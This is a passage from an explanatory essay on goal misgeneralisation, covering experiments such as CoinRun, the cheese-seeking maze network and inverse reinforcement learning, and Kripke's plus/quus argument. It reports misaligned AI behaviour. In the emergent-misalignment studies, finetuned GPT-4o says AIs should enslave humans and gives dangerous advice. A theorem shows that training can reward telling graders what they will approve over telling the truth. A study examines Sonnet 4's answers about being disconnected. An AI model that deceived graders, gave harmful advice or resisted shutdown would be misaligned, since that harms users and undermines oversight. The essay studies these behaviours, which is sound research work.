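D'Amour and colleagues also found near-ties in real data. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them causes a trait. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the same clusters. The models did about equally well on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data. A model's performance on this population was only weakly correlated with its performance on people outside it (a rank correlation of 0.135).

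For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some extra variation is unsurprising on a task that networks mostly fail. They therefore checked whether the spread in accuracy on another test, photographs of household objects in unusual positions, was larger than random errors would produce. It was larger, although still modest.

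Their language experiment comes closer to the robot's problem, because it measured which of two clues a network relied on. They pretrained five copies of a larger BERT from different seeds, then trained each copy 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally good at this, but they differed in how closely their similarity ratings between sentences about a profession and sentences about a woman followed the proportion of women in that profession. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and both the pretraining seed and the later seed affected them.

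### Newer experiments

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore get every answer right by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues then gave them strings such as "))((())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are badly nested.

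Most networks applied one rule or the other fairly consistently, so the networks formed distinct clusters. The linear robots, by contrast, can end at any mixture of redness and roundness. One-layer networks never learned to check nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

One of these settings was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In the linear robot, this would gradually erase the starting difference a − b, so chance would stop mattering and the robot would settle very close to (0.5, 0.5). In the transformers, weight decay also made the results more consistent, but it made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting and three-layer networks more likely to count. So inductive bias can depend on design details with no obvious connection to the task.

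A third cluster is harder to explain as a case of several goals doing equally well in training. Some one-layer networks without weight decay classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. This rule gets half of the false strings in the training data wrong, and the networks didn't follow it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings like those they had trained on. If so, the rule that governs a network's behaviour elsewhere may not be one that fits the training data perfectly. A red-ball robot might similarly go for the nearest object in a new room, even though it no longer did so by the end of training.

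Evidence from ordinary language-model pretraining is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights. Training generally went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far models with different seeds disagreed in their predictions of the next word or part of a word. The models' predictions first grew more alike, then diverged sharply. Only the larger models' predictions later converged again.

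This suggests that scale may reduce the role of chance. But the measure is an average over text, and agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. Models can agree closely on average and still disagree sharply about the few cases that separate two entangled features, as McCoy and colleagues' copies did. Chance also continues to have some influence. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could learn to tell apart the outputs of models that had trained on identical data and differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the data. These differences might be stylistic and have no bearing on anything like a goal.

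It is less clear whether starting weights or data order matters more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varies the two separately in models with 160 million weights. Different kinds of text mattered at much the same stages of training in either case, with slightly more variation when the order changed. This result concerns what influences a model during training and doesn't show how the model will generalise. In the linear robot, by contrast, order makes no difference to the final weights. *PolyPythias* and McCoy's study also concern models far smaller than today's leading ones, which cost too much for anyone to train 100 times to compare the results.

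### A theorem about ambiguous training

Friedl and colleagues proved that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The short proof starts with an agent that is as good as possible at fetching red things in every possible room. If the developers want red balls, and the training rooms are ambiguous between red things and red balls, this agent performs perfectly in training by the developers' standard. Training may therefore produce it, although it will do badly by that standard in a room full of red cubes.

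The proof assumes that training is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in the training rooms. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly as the developers being unable to tell which agent will result. But gradient descent itself may favour one agent. When roundness is signalled twice as strongly and the weights start from zero, it always produces a robot that prefers the blue ball, and developers who understood this could rely on it. The theorem therefore doesn't give a probability that the wrong agent will result. McCoy and colleagues' copies illustrate both possibilities. Training left open how they would treat swapped subjects and objects, but it reliably produced the same error on passives.

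Friedl and colleagues also show that training a model to answer questions truthfully can have a worse result than a tie. If graders make mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, giving the answers they will approve scores higher than giving true answers. Under the conditions of this second theorem, every agent that performs perfectly in training gives the answers that the graders will approve, including the false ones.

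Neither theorem shows more than underdetermination, because this formalism defines an agent as a function that assigns a policy to every possible change in the environment. The behaviour of each agent that training might produce is therefore fully specified for every new room, and the proof stipulates that one of these agents is optimal for red things everywhere.

The assumption of indifference also allows stranger agents. Perfect performance in the training rooms doesn't limit behaviour elsewhere, so training might produce an agent that, in other rooms, fetches the cube only when it approaches from the left. This agent also has a definite policy, but outside the training rooms it is optimal for neither red things nor balls. The theorem doesn't settle whether such an agent has a goal. Showing that it has none would require an argument about a single trained agent whose behaviour in every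 room is already known.

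## What have trained networks done when those features were separated?

Researchers have run real versions of the red-ball robot test, in which a red cube and a blue ball separate color from shape. They train a network in situations where two features appear together, then observe it where the features appear separately. The network might consistently pursue one feature, switch between them depending on the situation, or act so erratically that neither feature describes its behavior.

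### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported what they describe as the first such experiments on goals. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. The network earned a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right beside a wall, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together.

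The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Networks trained with other random seeds did the same.

Separating the two features even slightly in training changed the result. Networks trained with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and also reports that a network trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins everywhere else too. Rare examples changed the linear robot only slowly, but 2 per cent of levels had a large effect here over a training run of 200 million steps.

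The original network seems to have learned one clean proxy, with a small complication. It missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated that a network unable to see the coin would. This might reflect a weak attraction to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that its own standard network overperformed by 3.63 per cent, but it suggests that the network may simply have become good at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

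"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

Another part of the same network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor, which selects the movements. The actor and critic are separate outputs on top of shared layers. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked just before the wall. The actor is better evidence of the network's goal, because it alone moves the character once training ends. But if the network's goal is whatever the critic rates most highly, the network overshot its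 goal all 114 times.

### Yellow gems and surplus keys

Another experiment closely resembles the choice between the red cube and the blue ball. A network learned to walk through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, whose position changed each time. The researchers then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out cases where the line blocked the way to the gem, the network went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials.

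The reward had never favoured colour over shape, and networks from different seeds behaved alike, so inductive bias is a more likely explanation than chance. The result looks like a fairly clean proxy, "go to yellow things". The remaining 11 per cent may be noise, because the network's movements are partly random, or shape may have a weaker influence that determines the choice in certain mazes. An overall percentage can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show whether the same maze would produce the same choice again.

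The keys-and-chests experiment had a less clear-cut result. The network needed a key to open each chest, each key worked once, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was nearly always worthwhile. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. There the network made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

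Langosco and colleagues describe the network's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a different proxy in its version of the game, rewarding keys and chests alike. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues this proxy collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late.

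Both descriptions fit a network that hoards keys, so the experiment suggests a mixture with most of the weight on keys. They differ on whether a network has failed when it runs out of time with a chest still shut. It failed if it was after both keys and chests, but it may not have if it was after only keys and just tended to visit chests. Similarly, the pictures of keys fooled the network if it was after keys that it could pick up, but perhaps it was just after key-shaped patches on the screen.

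### Telling a goal from a habit

In these experiments, people watched a network and thought of a goal that would explain its movements. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a network is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment. On one, an agent is pursuing some goal R. On the other, a device is following a fixed table that lists a movement, or probabilities of movements, for each observation. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

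p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals and η(R) is the probability assigned to R before seeing the path. The probability under the second explanation is a similar sum over tables. If the first is higher on average, the network counts as pursuing a goal, and if it also earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralised.

The researchers tried this test on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. One script always walked to the square where the goal used to be, as the CoinRun network runs to where the coin used to be. The test gave it a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. Another script moved at random until it crossed a memorised route, and the test gave it a probability of 0.0674 of being an agent.

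Behaviour can provide good evidence that something is pursuing a goal, even the wrong one, but it is less useful for identifying which goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal R after seeing a path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R), the probability of the path given that goal times the goal's prior probability. If two goals make the path equally likely, observing it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. In the grid, the researchers gave every candidate goal the same prior probability, and the candidates were the open squares plus the goal's current position. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. A network that pursued the cheese in some places and the corner in others would match no single candidate on such a list.

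### Cheese, corner or both

Langosco's team also trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, which is another example of a clean proxy.

They repeated the training with the cheese at a random spot in a larger area around the corner. The larger the area, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but location kept influencing where it went until the area was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer always on the corner square during training. A mouse that walked to that square and stopped would often miss the cheese.

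Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it receives the whole maze as input at every step. In some new mazes the mouse goes to the cheese. In others it passes the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, and in a few it reaches neither.

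To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers picked mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They left out mazes with cheese in the 5 by 5 area and were left with 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances did better:

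| Distances in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| none (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| all three | 82.4% |
| all but the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| all but the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| all but the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, a few steps away, or close by in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd because walls often make the walk much longer, and a planner minimizing the time to reach cheese would count only steps. Turner had predicted this effect from shard theory, which says that seeing cheese nearby should trigger the influence that getting cheese in the past had reinforced.

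The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is weak, though. The model loses only 0.7 percentage points without it. Mini and colleagues ran smaller versions of the analysis on thirteen networks whose training areas ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. The straight-line distance made no difference in three of them and had the opposite effect in one. The evidence is much stronger for the distance between cheese and corner, which had an effect in the same direction in all thirteen. Networks that trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the top-right 2 by 2, never went after cheese outside the 5 by 5 area.

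The team expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated anything else as an exception. In an earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they call this a mistake and conclude that the network's goals are richer than any combination of the two. For example, the mouse often stops short of the corner, and in one maze it comes within three squares of the cheese and then heads for the corner instead.

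The maze network is the clearest case of a context-dependent mixture, but nobody has fully described the mixture. Predictions based on the three distances are still wrong in 17.6 per cent of cases. Some of these errors must be due to chance, since the network's outputs are probabilities. Others may depend on unmeasured features of the maze.

### Tracking the cheese and wanting it

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They visually identified eleven channels whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

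To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the numbers in all eleven channels with numbers from another maze. This changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information that affects its moves.

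The researchers also removed the cheese, chose a target square, and set the matching number in one channel to a high value. The mouse often went towards the target. To measure how well this worked, they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the steps along the shortest path to each target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

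These numbers are per-step probabilities rather than success rates. A mouse that took each of ten steps with a probability of 0.695 would follow the whole path without a detour only about 3 per cent of the time. Steering also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

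Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but a channel may encode where the cheese is without encoding a goal of reaching it. Similarly, moving the pin on a hiker's map changes where the hiker walks, but the pin is not the hiker's desire to reach the destination. The team's own blog post describes the channels as affecting the network "basically by passing messages about where the cheese is".

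Another of their experiments supports the objection. They recorded the network's internal activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then subtracted the activity recorded with the cheese removed. They call the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, as if they had removed its desire for cheese.

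But in some mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. That would be strange for a desire, but a signal for "no cheese here" would naturally be tied to a place. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the network could already detect the cheese. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects.

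The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version whose top-right open square was higher up. Adding the vector drew the mouse further into the corner, and subtracting it did nothing. They suspect it raises the priority of going to the corner, but it might equally carry the information that the corner is higher up than it really is.

All of this is consistent with the mouse's mixed behaviour. A later part of the network turns the cheese's position into movement in some mazes but not in others. If the network has anything like a wish for cheese, it presumably involves that later part, which these edits don't change.

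### A language model that learned to write unsafe code

The features that go together in a language model's training are much harder to identify, because the training text is so varied. Finetuning, a short further round of training on a narrow set of examples, allows a more controlled test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. These examples fit both a narrow habit of writing unsafe code and a general tendency to harm users. The two would lead to different answers when a user asks about something other than code.

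The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model never gave such answers. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

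Finetuning on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the network generalizes from the intention the examples seem to show, not from the flawed code alone.

But the model still typically refused openly harmful requests, and most of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. It gave misaligned answers more often when a question asked for the answer as Python code, as in the finetuning examples. Models trained to continue lists of numbers with ominous ones such as 666 and 911 gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same structure as their training examples. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed.

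In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined this unevenness in smaller open models. They asked each question 50 or 100 times and scored how harmless the answers were. In one case the scores ranged from 73 to 99, depending on the question. The network's internal activity on a question, recorded before finetuning, predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the later variation in scores. So the narrow examples alone didn't determine where the model would misbehave.

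Zhang and colleagues also looked for a solution that learned the narrow task equally well but changed other behaviour less. They varied the learning rate schedule when training on risky financial advice, and found no run that was clearly better. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. Inductive bias here seems to favour the broader of two patterns that fit the examples. Zhang and colleagues relate this to what Betley and others call weird generalization, in which finetuning on narrow behaviour changes behaviour more broadly.

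One of their results makes bad intentions a less convincing explanation. They finetuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers led to more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers led to some. Part of the effect may therefore be that finetuning weakens earlier safety training, which wouldn't require the model to acquire a new goal. Overall, emergent misalignment looks like a context-dependent mixture, though it is unclear whether its components are goals.

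### Systematic and random failure

A mixture can be stable, with the same situation always leading to the same choice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far language models fall short of this. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if the model's answers vary but are correct on average.

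For example, if a programming task has a single pass-or-fail test and a model passes it with probability p, the model's average score is p, while the correct score is 1. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of p. Error-incoherence on such a task therefore rises as the model improves, whatever causes its failures. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

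The main finding doesn't depend on this quirk. Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, although they also did worse on such questions. Hägele and colleagues then compared long and short attempts at the same question and found that the long ones were about equally accurate but considerably more incoherent. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

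Size had a less consistent effect. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their ability to head for the right point on average improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

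Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion goes beyond what they measured, because most of the tasks had a known correct answer and none was designed to separate a learned proxy from the intended goal. They believe the reward for these tasks was not seriously misspecified, and they expect consistent errors (bias) to outweigh inconsistent ones (variance) where it is. Bias also doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal, since a model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, as expected from theory, but an agent usually can't undo an action and try it again.

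One of the study's examples is closer to a question about goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. This is the best candidate here for a case with no stable aim, since each answer would give a different impression of whether the model would resist being switched off. However, for open-ended questions, the study measures how much the answers differ as text, and two answers can differ in wording or emphasis while expressing the same preference. Even if the preferences do vary, the samples only show how the model talks about disconnection, not whether it would act to prevent it.

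### What behaviour can show

A test can distinguish between two goals that fit a network's earlier behavior equally well. When the CoinRun character could walk through the wall, "go right" and "go to the wall" predicted different movements, and the network moved as only "go right" predicted. Researchers could keep running such tests for a very long time on a network as small as the one in the maze. Suppose they eventually tested every possible maze and knew the exact probability of every move from every square.

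Two people could still disagree about why a mouse walks past cheese in the bottom-left of a maze. One might say that it wants cheese anywhere but is bad at noticing it far from the corner where cheese appeared in training. The other might say that it notices the cheese but wants only cheese near that corner. With suitable details filled in, both accounts predict the same probabilities in every maze, but the mouse has made a mistake only on the first account.

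The mouse's switching between cheese and corner doesn't show that this disagreement has no answer, because its goal may be a definite if-else compromise of the kind Kokotajlo describes. Sonnet 4's varied answers don't show it either, because someone can have a definite goal and pursue it erratically, as people do when they are tired or drunk. To establish indeterminacy in either case, one would also have to show that nothing else about the network makes one of the accounts right.

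## If a network's outputs are fixed, how could its goal not be?

If a network's weights are frozen, it seems that no fact about its goal could be missing. The red-ball robot, for example, has an output for every image its camera could produce. A camera with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce 256 to the power of 30,000 images, a huge but finite number, and some of those images show the red cube. An objector can therefore say that if the robot's response to the cube is already settled, so is its goal, because having a goal is just a matter of what one would do to achieve it.

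The first half of this argument is right, but it is doubtful that what the robot would do determines what would count as a success for it.

### Plus and quus

The best-known challenge to that step comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents his example of someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and calculates 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant quus, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer consistent with what they meant before is 5.

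The sceptic isn't exploiting a poor memory. She allows the person perfect knowledge of their past behaviour and their own mind, and asks which fact makes it true that they meant addition. If they can't name one even then, she concludes that there isn't one. (Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he did not himself endorse it.)

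The obvious reply is that the person would have said 125 if asked. The objector made the same argument about the robot, using its weights instead of a speaker's dispositions. Kripke answers that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the person would die before hearing them in full, and so would give no answer. This problem doesn't arise for the robot, because it has a response to each of its finitely many images.

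His other main answer, that people are disposed to make mistakes, does apply to the robot. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one will give wrong sums, and we don't say that they are correctly calculating something else. The answer they should give is what matters, and a list of the answers they would give doesn't show which one that is. The same is true of desires. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who wants to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 doesn't get what they want by smoking a Café Crème. Even if they would take the Café Crème from a dark cupboard by mistake, they still want the Bolivar.

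The robot that fetches the red cube may be trying to fetch red things, or it may be trying to fetch balls and misjudging the cube's shape. As with the mouse that walks past distant cheese, both explanations can predict the same output for every input, so we can't tell which is right by testing the robot on more images.

Kripke also considers a machine built to add. Its gears can slip and its parts can melt, and the resulting errors count as malfunctions because the designer meant the machine to do something else. This standard works for a pocket calculator, but applying it to a trained network would make goal misgeneralisation impossible by definition. The developers meant the robot to fetch red balls, so every cube it fetched would be a malfunction, whatever goal training had given it.

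The argument of Kripke's sceptic is too general to single out particular networks as lacking a fact about their goals. If it works, nobody has ever meant addition by "plus", and the robot has no goal even in the training room. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable". But someone can reject it and still accept that a list of dispositions doesn't supply the standard for judging those dispositions. Something else may supply that standard for people and most networks, but not for a few networks.

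Language models provide a real case that resembles quus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models that added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but whose accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They tried six published methods for encouraging the right rule. Many improved performance on longer sums, but none removed the collapse.

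Barman and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't acquired the rule for addition, because a system that had it should get gradually worse instead of failing abruptly. The abrupt failure is reasonable evidence, but their conclusion also depends on a view of what slips look like. They also ask how anyone could know that a model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. With a frozen model, one can run longer sums to see what it outputs. It is harder to tell whether the wrong answers are failed attempts at addition or correct results of something else.

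### Recovering a reward from a complete policy

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour, is a mathematical version of the same problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) considers the case where the observer knows the entire policy. This is exactly the case the objector raises, and even here many reward functions make the observed policy optimal.

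The simplest of them is a constant. Suppose the robot gets a reward c at every step, and each later step counts for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Its total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one that fetches cubes and the one that spins in circles. Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. This is a sensible way to get a useful answer, but it gives no reason to think that the chosen reward is what the agent was after.

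Rewards that do favour some policies can also be impossible to tell apart. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to a state s, provided that it is 0 in states where the task has ended. Changing the reward for moving from s to s′ from R to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Suppose Φ is 1 beside a ball and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Rolling up to a ball then earns an extra 0.9. Leaving it on the next step costs 1, which counts as 0.9 because it comes a step later, so the two cancel. Over a whole run the additions always sum to −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A robot that enjoys being near balls and hates leaving them can thus behave just like one that cares only about what ends up in the bin.

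*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Many more changes are safe within one particular environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards each kind of data leaves possible, and when the ambiguity matters. It does no harm if every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. It is mostly harmless for finding a good policy in the same environment, but can become serious if the environment changes.

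Suppose a button in the training room releases a ball half the time and a cube half the time. The robot can press it or wait, and waiting earns 0.2. All four rewards below make pressing the better choice during training. Then someone rewires the button so that it releases only cubes.

| Reward for a ball | Reward for a cube | Average reward for pressing in the training room | Reward for pressing after the rewiring |
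|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | −10 | 0.5 | −10 |

If the rewired button looks the same, a robot without memory presses it as before. Pressing it is a mistake in the first and last rows and the right choice in the other two. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects differ between two environments, then for any average value we choose, some reward fits the first environment equally well and gives the action that value in the second. Their result requires rewards that can depend on what an action leads to, as they do here.

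The objector can ask to see the robot in more rooms, including some where the wiring is visible, and this does help. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that watching an optimal agent in environments with every possible dynamics leaves open only the scale and zero point of its rewards. But an optimal agent never misjudges anything, so assuming that the robot is optimal means assuming that the cube wasn't a mistake, which is the point in dispute.

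Weaker assumptions exist, but they aren't obviously better. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that most algorithms rely on one of three models of how behaviour relates to preferences. All three in effect treat the agent as optimal with some noise, which is usually wrong for people. It is also wrong for a robot that always mistakes cubes for balls, because that error is consistent, not noisy.

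### One policy, several planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error, so it would include the robot's poor eyesight. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the agent's policy.

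Every reward fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Given perfect knowledge of what the robot does, at least three pairs explain why it fetches the cube:

| Planner | Reward for fetching | Reward for leaving | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | fetches |
| chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | fetches |
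| ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | fetches |

The second row is an example of a general trick. If a planner and a reward fit a policy, so does the reversed reward paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. A robot that wants balls and is good at getting them therefore produces the same outputs as one that hates balls and consistently acts against its own preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the perverse robot is not a needlessly complicated hypothesis, though most people would say it is. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both parts adds only two minus signs, so the perverse pair is almost as simple as the original. Pairs like those in the first and third rows are also close to the simplest possible. A short extra instruction is enough to generate the policy from any pair that fits, so no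 such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short instruction is enough to build either kind of pair from the policy, by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does or by using a planner that ignores rewards.

This argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the favoured pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore confine it to "reasonable" languages, which express basic operations briefly, though "reasonable" is hard to define precisely. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than these odd ones, because human biases are irregular. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

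A small robot might have a much simpler sensible account, perhaps "after balls, but takes anything red for one". It still wouldn't win by much. A program for an odd pair can include the sensible account as a component, work out what a ball-seeker with poor eyesight would do, and then reward exactly that. At best, simplicity of this kind ends in a near-tie. (Whether the content of some goals makes them more eligible than others is a separate question.)

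Armstrong and Mindermann think that choosing the right pair requires normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. They don't conclude that people have no preferences. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, but that doesn't make the assumptions true. If the assumptions are true because of something in the agent, the goal is merely hard to infer. If they are only habits of the people judging the agent, and those habits don't settle the case of the cube, there may be no fact about the goal in that case.

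### A strange goal instead of none

The objector can also accept whatever goal the outputs fit, however odd. The linear robot that started with more weight on redness scored the cube slightly higher than the blue ball. Perhaps its goal is items that are as red and round as possible, with redness counting a little more. On this view, a network always has a definite goal, which is whatever it scores highest.

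The philosopher Henry Jackman makes a parallel point about quus in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*. He says that if someone's dispositions did turn out to favour quus, this would show only that the person had, surprisingly, meant quus, not that there was no fact about what they meant.

The strength of this reply depends on what the network does with its scores. Suppose the robot scores the items in a room and then plans a route to the highest-scoring one. Getting that item is an odd goal, but it explains some of the robot's behaviour. We can use it to predict that the robot will steer round a chair, take the long way if a door is shut, and go back for the item if it drops it. We couldn't predict any of this from a list of what the robot has fetched before. The robot can also fail to get the item, for instance by running out of battery on the way.

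Suppose the robot scores only movements, and always makes the movement with the highest score. Its supposed goal is then just a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the regret, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one, is then zero everywhere. No action could be a mistake under such a goal, so it only restates the behaviour.

Even the route-planning robot leaves the original question open. Suppose someone smears red paint on the lens, and the robot brings back grey boxes because they now score highly. Those boxes are successes if its goal is to fetch the highest-scoring item, but mistakes if its goal is to fetch red things. Choosing the first, odd goal means deciding that scores can never be wrong, and the outputs don't support that over the alternative. The odd goal is also less definite than it sounds, because an item may score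 highest from the doorway and second from the window, and the goal doesn't specify which view counts.

### Dispositions to correct mistakes

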